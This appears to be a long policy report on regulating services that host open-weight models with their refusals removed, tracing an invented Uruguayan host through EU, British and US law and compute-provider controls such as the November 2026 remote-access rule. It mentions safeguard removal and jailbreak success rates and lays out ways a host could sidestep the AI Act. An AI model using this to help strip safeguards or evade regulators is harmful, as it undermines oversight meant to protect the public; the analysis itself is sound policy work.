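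Closed models are more capable, but their safeguards make them harder to misuse. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A skilled attacker might therefore get more from a closed model than from an unrestricted host. But each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice, and the Combating Terrorism Center stresses that a developer can see who is using a closed model and for what. Customers of an unrestricted host don't need to make these attempts and face much less risk of a ban.

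| | Altered model at home | Unrestricted host | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model available | Whatever the user's hardware can run | The largest open-weight models | The developer's strongest public model |
| Refusals | Few or none | Whatever limits the host keeps | Many, though skilled users defeat some |
| Who can read the requests | The user alone | The host | The developer or its partner |
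| Who can end access | Nobody | The host | The developer or its partner |

A host can log, filter and refuse requests, which gives hosted models one public-safety advantage over downloaded ones. Even a host that rejects almost all of a developer's limits could block a few subjects, keep records for the police or close the account of someone who is plainly attacking a hospital. But in May 2025, The Strategist described online services that promised to keep no logs, took payment in cryptocurrency and advertised their low refusal rates. People could find them with an ordinary web search.

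Logs can also do harm, because they expose dissidents and patients as well as criminals. Filtering by subject would be less intrusive than keeping every conversation, and it could prevent much of the harm from sexual abuse material. It would work less well for cybersecurity, where the host has to guess whether a customer owns the network under attack.

Closing every unrestricted host would mostly affect customers who want the largest open-weight models but cannot run them themselves. These customers include the defenders to whom Abliteration advertises and the less skilled attackers those defenders hope to stop. The closures would not affect people who run small models at home.

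## Whose law applies when host, server and user are in different countries?

Larkfield, the invented company with a Uruguayan registration and Malaysian servers, can serve as a test case. Suppose it has moved its engineers from Portugal to Uruguay, so nobody who works for it is in the European Union. It has removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and a total of 20,000 subscribers in Germany, Britain and California each pay $30 a month for text chat. Its revenue is $7.2 million a year, a quarter of it from Germany. In this example, neither Uruguay nor Malaysia forbids the business.

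The EU and California have laws that apply to Larkfield, and Britain has one that could. But few of these laws require a host to keep a model's refusals, and none of the three governments can easily collect a fine from a company with no staff or property on its territory.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of a foreign chatbot

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to Larkfield despite its location. The amended text in *Article 2 Scope* covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, and foreign companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU. Larkfield meets both tests because it sells subscriptions to Germans.

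The output test is less clear for a company that has a few European customers it did not seek. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the article depends on where the output is used, while a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended" for use in the EU. A host that had never advertised in Europe might rely on the recital. Larkfield, which earns $1.8 million a year from Germany, could hardly do so.

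A company's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. Larkfield sells the chat service under its own name, so it is the provider, and a German marketing agency that subscribes is a deployer. People who subscribe for personal use have no deployer duties.

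Providers bear most of the Act's obligations, but the provider of an ordinary chatbot has few. It must tell people they are dealing with a machine. It must also mark its output, including text, as AI-generated in a form that software can read (quoted in full in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Services on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Neither duty affects what the model will answer.

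The Act is much stricter about high-risk systems, such as those for certain uses in education. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who changes a system or its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk may become its provider and take on the heavier duties. It adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern. Larkfield sells its chatbot for any use, so the chatbot would probably not count as high-risk unless Larkfield began advertising it to, for example, examination boards.

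### When a modified model gets a new provider

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that apply to the model's provider. For GLM-5.3 that is normally Z.AI, since Europeans can download the weights. Larkfield would have to follow them only if its changes made it the provider of a modified model. The Act doesn't specify how large a change this takes, so the main guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

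In that document, the European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

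Larkfield comes nowhere near a third. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations in training for each of the model's active parameters (the numbers in its weights that it uses at any one time) and each token of text. Suppose Larkfield retrains a model with 40 billion active parameters on a billion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 14,000 times what Larkfield used. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, and Larkfield would still have used less than one percent of that. A modification can take even less computing than Larkfield's, since the Financial Times needed only minutes to modify Llama 3.3.

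Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still reasonably argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since a model that helps anyone write an exploit is more dangerous than one that usually declines. But under another part of the guidelines, when a developer asks for its model to be taken out of the systemic-risk category, the Commission won't accept the model's safeguards as a reason, because it ties the category to capabilities. Larkfield could reply that, by the same reasoning, removing safeguards doesn't create systemic risk.

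I would not expect that reply to settle the matter in court.

The guidelines list systemic risk separately from capabilities among the things a modifier can change, which suggests that one can change without the other. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark. The same page states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

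As the provider of a modified model with systemic risk, Larkfield would have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the EU. It could not use the Act's exemptions for open-source models, because they don't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission also denies those exemptions to a provider that offers its model only through a platform that charges for access.

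A developer's licence could also make Larkfield the model's provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. Such an exclusion in Z.AI's licence could change Larkfield's legal position more than removing nearly all of the model's refusals would.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers that breach their duties, although developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. Unless Larkfield counts as a provider, the Commission can use this power only against Z.AI, which cannot recall the weights.

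### The ban on sexual imagery

One part of the AI Act does require safeguards directly. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

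An unrestricted image generator would clearly fall under this second test, and its provider couldn't defend itself by saying customers chose the pictures. But Larkfield sells text, and the wording Jarovsky quotes covers "images, videos, audio or similar material" of identifiable people. A written story is probably not similar enough. For child sexual abuse material, the ban uses the definitions in an older directive that deals with visual depictions and live performances. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the meaning of "similar material" may become clearer.

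The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 percent of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. Seven percent of Larkfield's turnover is $504,000, so even if it added an image generator and broke the ban, it could owe at most that amount for an infringement, less than a third of what it earns in Germany each year. For failing to mark its text, the limit would be 3 percent, or $216,000.

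### Avoiding the AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes three kinds of "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Under the EU AI Act, these are staying outside the Act's scope, using its exemptions, and getting into a category with lighter duties.

Moving servers abroad is the obvious example of the first, but it would do little for Larkfield, because the rule for providers depends on the EU market and the rule for foreign companies depends on where people use the output. Yew and colleagues think avoidance is more likely to work for a business that puts something between the AI and its European customers. For example, a person outside the EU might read a model's output and send customers only a decision based on it, and the company could argue that no AI output had reached Europe. This would not suit Larkfield,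 because a chatbot's customers want the output itself.

Larkfield could more plausibly claim that it doesn't serve the EU. It might ban European customers in its terms and make little effort to find those who sign up anyway. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify that the Act still covers companies that knowingly ignore such use. Until lawmakers do, a regulator would need evidence of what the company knew, such as its billing records, which would be in Uruguay.

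The lighter categories help Larkfield most. Removing refusals requires so little computing that Larkfield benefits from the one-third criterion without doing anything to qualify for it. Yew and colleagues foresee companies limiting technical changes to avoid becoming providers of high-risk systems, and they criticise computing power as a measure of risk in general. It is an especially poor measure for a host that removes safeguards, since a change that requires little computing can greatly affect what users can do.

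Their examples are mostly predictions. When they wrote, they found little documented avoidance of the Act, and no court had interpreted it. They cite an estimate that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Larkfield's few duties would cost much less. But a company facing costs near that figure and a maximum fine of about half a million dollars would have little financial reason to comply, particularly if it doubted anyone could collect the fine.

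### Britain's Online Safety Act and the 4chan dispute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its closest law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The Act can apply to a foreign service that has a significant number of British users, targets the British market, or poses a material risk of significant harm to people in Britain. Larkfield would probably meet at least one of these tests.

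But the Act was written mainly for services where people encounter material from other users or from the web. In November 2024, Ofcom said in guidance that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users or if it searches several websites. Services that publish pornography must also check users' ages, unless the material is only text. A private chatbot that writes text without searching the web can therefore fall outside all three categories. If Larkfield let subscribers publish their conversations on its site, it would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content there.

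In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Larkfield would then have to deal with illegal output even in private conversations. This would restore some refusals, but only where the output itself was illegal. British law forbids some terrorist material, for example, while much general advice about computer security is legal to write.

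Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Larkfield's maximum fine would be £18 million, which is about three times its annual revenue and far above the EU's limit for a small company. The size of the fine matters only if Ofcom can collect it.

The best test so far is Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board that says it has no presence in Britain. Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for information about its revenue. 4chan did not supply them, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £450,000 because the site lacked age checks to keep children from pornography. 4chan's lawyers have said it will not pay. 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August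 2025, arguing that Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

American courts generally do not collect another government's fines, so 4chan can ignore Ofcom with little immediate consequence. Larkfield would have no such constitutional protection in Uruguay, but Ofcom would still need a Uruguayan court's help to collect. The greater difference is that Larkfield depends on monthly subscriptions, and Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service. It can also seek orders requiring internet providers to block a service or app stores to remove it.

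Other foreign sites have responded to Ofcom by blocking visitors from Britain. This partly suits both sides, because the site avoids further trouble and Ofcom can show that fewer British people will reach it. A determined user can still get around the block by appearing to be in another country.

### Why American thresholds miss a small host

No federal law requires Abliteration, in Palo Alto, to keep safeguards, and none requires Larkfield to keep them when it sells to Californians. Ordinary criminal law still applies, but to convict Larkfield's founder of aiding a computer crime, prosecutors would normally have to prove that he meant to help, and selling a general-purpose chatbot doesn't prove that.

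Congress is considering several bills on dangerous AI. Most would apply to the largest developers, as do the main duties in California's law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom or what it covers | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Main duties: developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Outside |
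| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision in the House | Developers of frontier models | Probably outside |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Probably outside |
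| Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act | A proposal from July | Among other things, software meant to bypass AI safety controls | Possibly inside |

The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, nearly three times what Larkfield earns in a year.

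Larkfield would never receive such an order. Its $7.2 million in revenue is 1.4 percent of the $500 million threshold, and at $30 a month it would need about 1.39 million subscribers to reach it, almost 70 times as many as it has. Its own computing costs are smaller still. If it rented 64 chips for a week at $3 an hour each, it would pay:

64 × 168 × $3 = $32,256

That is about one three-thousandth of $100 million. The bill's test is based on the cost of training the system, so a regulator might also count what Z.AI spent on the original model. But the bill would apply to Larkfield only if it met both tests, and it would still not meet the revenue test.

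Thresholds like these spare small developers the cost of rules meant for large ones, and they work reasonably well when the company that offers a model also paid to train it. With an open-weight model, these can be different companies. Z.AI paid for the training, and Larkfield gets the capabilities by downloading the model. Any state law with similar thresholds, in Illinois or elsewhere, would also fail to cover Larkfield.

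The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Larkfield has developed little of its model, so the sponsors probably don't have companies like it in mind. The Senate draft would let the government block the release of unsafe models and require developers to design against catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the draft would cover.

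Two other proposals would regulate conduct instead of size. Senator Mark Warner wants to ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on its wording, the ban could cover Weidmann's tool, altered models, and hosts that sell access to them. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who disable technical safeguards. Two other bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. A host might count as an operator, although the customer who instructed the agent seems a more natural target.

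None of this was law in early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Ted Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January. The FRONTIER Act is less settled. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Democratic rewrite that would override only weaker state laws. Either version would probably still let states regulate the removal of safeguards, because that is a different subject.

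California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has no size threshold. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that prevents the bot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. The law covers bots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, so it might cover Larkfield's, depending on how the service works. Abliteration's block on self-harm writing may reduce its exposure to such claims.

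### Is an unrestricted model protected speech?

An American law that required hosts to keep models' refusals in place would face a First Amendment challenge. A host could argue that the government was deciding what text a service may produce, and courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government would reply that it was regulating what a product does, such as breaking into computers.

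Existing cases support parts of both arguments. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on software for defeating the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. This precedent helps Warner's proposal, which also covers tools for getting past a technical restriction. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though her ruling does not bind other courts.

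A foreign host has a weaker First Amendment claim than Abliteration would. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from other countries only if the addressee asked for it. Larkfield's Californian subscribers could similarly argue that they have a right to receive its answers.

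A narrow law would be the easiest to defend. Congress could probably forbid a host to give working attack code to someone it knows is planning a crime. A rule requiring models to refuse whole subjects would be much harder to defend because it would also cover the satire and protest flyers that some mainstream models refuse to write.

### What can a state do to a host that isn't there?

If Larkfield ignores a valid claim by Germany, Britain or California, a fine may achieve little, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The American company built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. Several European data-protection authorities fined it tens of millions of euros in total and struggled to collect. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million and said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

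Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) identifies platforms hosted outside the EU as a particular challenge for the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes. Regulators therefore turn to companies within their reach. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which applies to large online platforms.

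In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content. DeepSeek had failed to comply with a request to stop sending German users' data to China or withdraw the app. The complaint concerned privacy, but a regulator could use the same procedure against an app that broke the AI Act. Reporting an app would have less effect on Larkfield, which people can reach through a browser.

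Governments can also have internet providers block a website, though Ofcom needs a court order to do this. EU product-safety rules allow national authorities to restrict access to a site when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The United States has no general system for blocking foreign websites, and creating one would raise the First Amendment question again. Blocking stops casual visitors, such as curious teenagers, but it would probably deter criminals less, because people can get around it with common software that hides their location, and the host can move to a new address.

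Pressure from card companies could hurt Larkfield more. Each subscriber brings in $360 a year, so losing 1,400 of them would cost as much annually as the highest EU fine. If the card companies dropped Larkfield, it could ask for cryptocurrency, as some services described in The Strategist in 2025 already did, but many ordinary customers would not bother. Business customers might also have trouble justifying the payment to their accountants. Card companies don't always need a court order, so they can act quickly, but a lawful host has little chance to defend itself.

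Larkfield also depends on the compute provider in Malaysia and on the company that registered its web address. Neither company has to be Malaysian or Uruguayan. An American company runs the registry for every address ending in .com, and an American court can order it to take an address away from its holder. The compute provider may also have American owners, and it could shut the service down everywhere at once.

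The remaining option is to arrest someone. French police detained Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, during an investigation into crimes committed through the service. An arrest requires a suspected crime, but breaches of the AI Act lead mainly to administrative fines. In Britain, however, ignoring Ofcom's demands for information can be a criminal offence. An American prosecutor with evidence that Larkfield knowingly helped a hacker could charge its founder and seek his arrest when he travels.

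The threat of arrest could make it hard for the founder to visit customers, attend conferences or take a flight that stops in a country that might arrest him. If he stayed in Uruguay, prosecutors would have to request his extradition, which normally requires that the conduct is also a crime there.

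## Can the companies that rent out computing power stop it?

The Malaysian data centre that rents chips to Larkfield could shut down the service within minutes, even if Larkfield's founder never left Uruguay. Larkfield would then need another supplier with enough of the right chips. Far fewer companies can rent out those chips than can download GLM-5.3. Many suppliers are American, and others have bought chips that remain subject to American export law. For these reasons, researchers have for several years seen compute providers as a natural place to enforce rules on AI.

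The data centre has little reason to act on its own, however. Larkfield pays its bills and breaks no Malaysian law, and its account looks like that of any other company with a chatbot.

### What a data centre can see

The provider could not tell Larkfield from a company that sells homework help by looking at its records of billing, chip use, electricity and data traffic. Removing a model's refusals changes the values of some weights but not their number, so the altered model takes up the same memory as the original and does the same amount of arithmetic for each token.

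Reading the customer's files would be of limited help, because someone has to send a model requests to learn whether it refuses them. The provider could compare Larkfield's copy with the one Z.AI published and see that they differ, but a copy that a hospital had adapted for its own work would also differ.

TechCrunch's reporters learned what Abliteration's model would write by prompting it, and anyone can test Larkfield this way for $30. A compute provider could also open an account, or wait for somebody to complain. This wouldn't work with a host that accepted only customers it knew. But when a service advertises to the public, the provider's ignorance is less of an obstacle than the fact that it has no duty to check.

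### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Banks must establish who their customers are before opening an account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity first, and Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips could use them over the internet.

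Under the proposal, the government would set a threshold for computing use. Providers would have to identify customers who exceeded it, keep records on them and report any who matched a high-risk profile. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations, so Egan and Heim think the scheme could work without sacrificing privacy. They also see an advantage over export bans, because a provider can suspend remote access at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip. They advise against cutting off Chinese customers altogether, partly because those customers would then build their own capacity or find it elsewhere.

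The scheme was meant to catch companies that train the most capable models. In a footnote, Egan and Heim leave inference out of the discussion, though they suggest that governments might want to oversee it later. A threshold suited to training would miss a host by a wide margin. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips can together do at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so to reach that figure they would need:

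10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 200 years

A threshold low enough to catch those sixteen chips would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for compute providers, including security and enforcement, but only part of it would help against Larkfield. Better security would change nothing because the weights are free to download. Records could help the police after a crime if the provider's country cooperated. The provider can already enforce a decision by closing the account, but it first needs a rule for which accounts to close and a way to check accounts against that rule.

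*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the case for using cloud companies in this way extends to inference, because the same companies supply the chips for it. However, checks on training concern a few large customers with long jobs, while checks on inference would have to cover enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Checks on inference would also intrude more on privacy if anyone had to examine individual requests.

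### The customer-identification rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines, based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

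The proposal would have required American companies that rent out servers to run customer identification programmes and ensure that their foreign resellers did too. They would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identified the account's ultimate owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model which could help with malicious hacking. The commerce secretary could have restricted accounts in a country where many people used American servers for cyberattacks, so if a government tolerated such attacks, its country's businesses might have lost access to those servers.

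If Larkfield had rented from an American provider, it would have had to identify itself. But the proposal did not require the provider to ask what Larkfield's model would write, and Larkfield's small modification would probably not have counted as training a large model.

Critics were more worried about everyone else's privacy. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has checked, so it might have to ask all of them for identification. Some people have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as journalists who receive leaked documents or activists who help others get around censorship. The records could also attract thieves and governments. Supporters could reply that nobody would have inspected what customers ran on the servers. That would have protected privacy, but it also meant that the checks would have done little about a customer like Larkfield, which runs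 a problematic business under its real name.

The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on training. Trump's own 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

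The United States has since introduced checks on data centres' customers for a different purpose, which is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of computing power that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, introduced the checks in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and it applies while the Bureau takes comments for 60 days.

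Its main provision covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them. A supplier needs a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for companies based in restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the Bureau's measure of a chip's processing power. A company counts as based in a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Bureau decides each application individually.

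Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and 24 countries under American arms embargoes. The 24 are Russia and Belarus in Europe; Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen in the Middle East; China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia and Afghanistan in the rest of Asia; Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela in the Americas; and Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Africa. Some other summaries count 22. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Uruguay is not on the list.

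The rule can apply to data centres anywhere outside the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States, because the chips there have not left the country. If Abliteration's servers are in the United States, the rule does not affect them. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

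Several provisions are meant to stop companies from getting around the limit. The threshold covers linked data centres that share a customer's work, as well as single sites. The Bureau also reads the word "for" broadly. If a customer in an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one, the computing power it uses to do so can count towards the threshold. The one notable exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend items, such as products in an online shop. Katten notes that the exemption does not cover any system that generates text, so it would not help a language-model host.

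### Who has to check the customers?

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A chip supplier therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions. It must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

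The duties continue after delivery. If a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use might require one. If a data centre begins providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres already doing this have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get one.

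An older control applies at any size. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company based in a restricted country. The Bureau now says this has always included cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review calls this interpretation surprising, because many companies had understood that renting was allowed.

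The new rule also makes it harder for foundries to produce advanced chips for designers in certain countries. It formally repeals the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removes an export control on the weights of advanced models. That control exempted published weights, so it would not have affected a host that uses an open-weight model.

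### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

To calculate a chip's TPP, one takes its peak speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review gives the same number of chips and the same result for the older H100. Lawyers regard the new limit as low because the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence.

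The hardware requirement is still very high for a host. The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, take up about 1.05 terabytes. Eight H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.13 terabytes, barely enough for the weights. Sixteen hold 2.26 terabytes, which leaves ample room for the working memory the model needs during conversations.

16 × 15,832 = 253,312 TPP, or 2.1 percent of the threshold

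Even Kimi K3, a download of about 1.56 terabytes, would fit on those sixteen chips.

Larkfield might need several copies of its model to serve 20,000 subscribers at busy times, but it could not afford enough chips to reach the threshold. At $3 an hour, a chip costs $26,280 a year, so Larkfield's entire revenue of $7.2 million would rent about 274 chips, or 36 percent of the threshold.

Larkfield's chips do not count toward the limit, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what the model will output. Using GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, does not change this, because Z.AI does not use the computing power. If Larkfield sold access to Chinese companies, some of its use might count, but it would remain far below the limit.

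| Invented customer of a foreign data centre | H200s it rents | Share of the data centre | Does its remote use trigger a licence requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, with an unrestricted model | 16 | Any | No |
| A Belarusian host, with an unrestricted model | 16 | 2 percent | No |
| The same Belarusian host | 16 | 80 percent | Yes, under the older control |
| A Chinese hospital group, with a heavily filtered model | 1,000 | 20 percent | Yes, under the new threshold |

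The hospital group has the safest model in the table. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, which is to limit what China and other restricted countries can do with American chips, but it means the rule would restrain an unrestricted host only by accident.

### Malaysia and the other added destinations

Another part of the rule affects Larkfield indirectly, through its choice of country. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because the Bureau thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up with prohibited users. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight also describe a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, although the Bureau's summary lists only the other five.

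Companies that are headquartered in the US, or whose ultimate parent is, don't need these licences if their suppliers send the Bureau monthly reports. A Malaysian-owned data centre would therefore need permission for its next shipment, while an American-owned competitor nearby would not. Over time this may make chips scarcer for local owners and move business to American owners, which the US government can regulate more easily. But the requirement applies when chips move, so Larkfield can probably keep renting chips that are already installed.

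Malaysia is also paying more attention. In November its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such figures would show where the chips are, but not which models run on them.

The Bureau also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require licences for more chip exports or lower their status in the American export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals who take part in the evasion could face temporary export bans or be put on the Entity List. Suppliers generally need a licence to send controlled American goods to any person or organisation on that list.

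These measures come close to penalizing countries for being permissive jurisdictions. But they would penalize a country for letting restricted companies get computing power, not for letting Larkfield sell a chatbot that answers almost anything. The US government could adopt similar penalties for countries that shelter unrestricted hosts, though it would find them hard to justify while such hosts operate openly in California.

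Congress may tighten the chip export rules further. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to do so in the year-end defence bill, after allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had helped provide restricted chips to China. Those efforts also concern who gets the chips.

### Does the Bureau have the authority?

The Bureau's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the movement of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip doesn't obviously move any of them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the Bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its rules. The Bureau reasoned that the provider did not ship or transmit anything controlled to the customer.

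The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access. From this, WilmerHale infers that the Bureau thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Bureau has authority for every part of the rule.

The rule is probably easier to defend where it requires a licence for new chips bound for a particular kind of data centre, because export law has long let the government block a shipment based on what the recipient will do with it. It is harder to justify requiring a licence for chips that have been abroad for years and stay in the same racks. The Bureau calls a change in their use a "transfer", although the only thing that changes is who logs in. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not say exactly which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

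The rule would be difficult to challenge in court, because the 2018 act exempts the Bureau's work from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A data centre operator might also prefer to comply rather than risk its supply of chips.

The doubts would be greater if the Bureau used the same powers against unrestricted models. It can attach conditions to the licences it grants, so it could perhaps require a Malaysian data centre to refuse hosts that lack safeguards. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that already sets conditions concerning customers. Under it, some exports of H200-class chips to China qualify for individual review only with know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards. A condition about what a model may write would go further, and the Bureau would have to explain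 how it related to national security or foreign policy.

### What twenty controls on inference can do

Checks on customers are only one way to control a model in use. Ansari reviewed twenty controls that could apply while a model is running, and sorted them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ansari rated the readiness of each on a four-level scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using academic work and documents from four technology vendors, and took the more cautious view where the sources disagreed.

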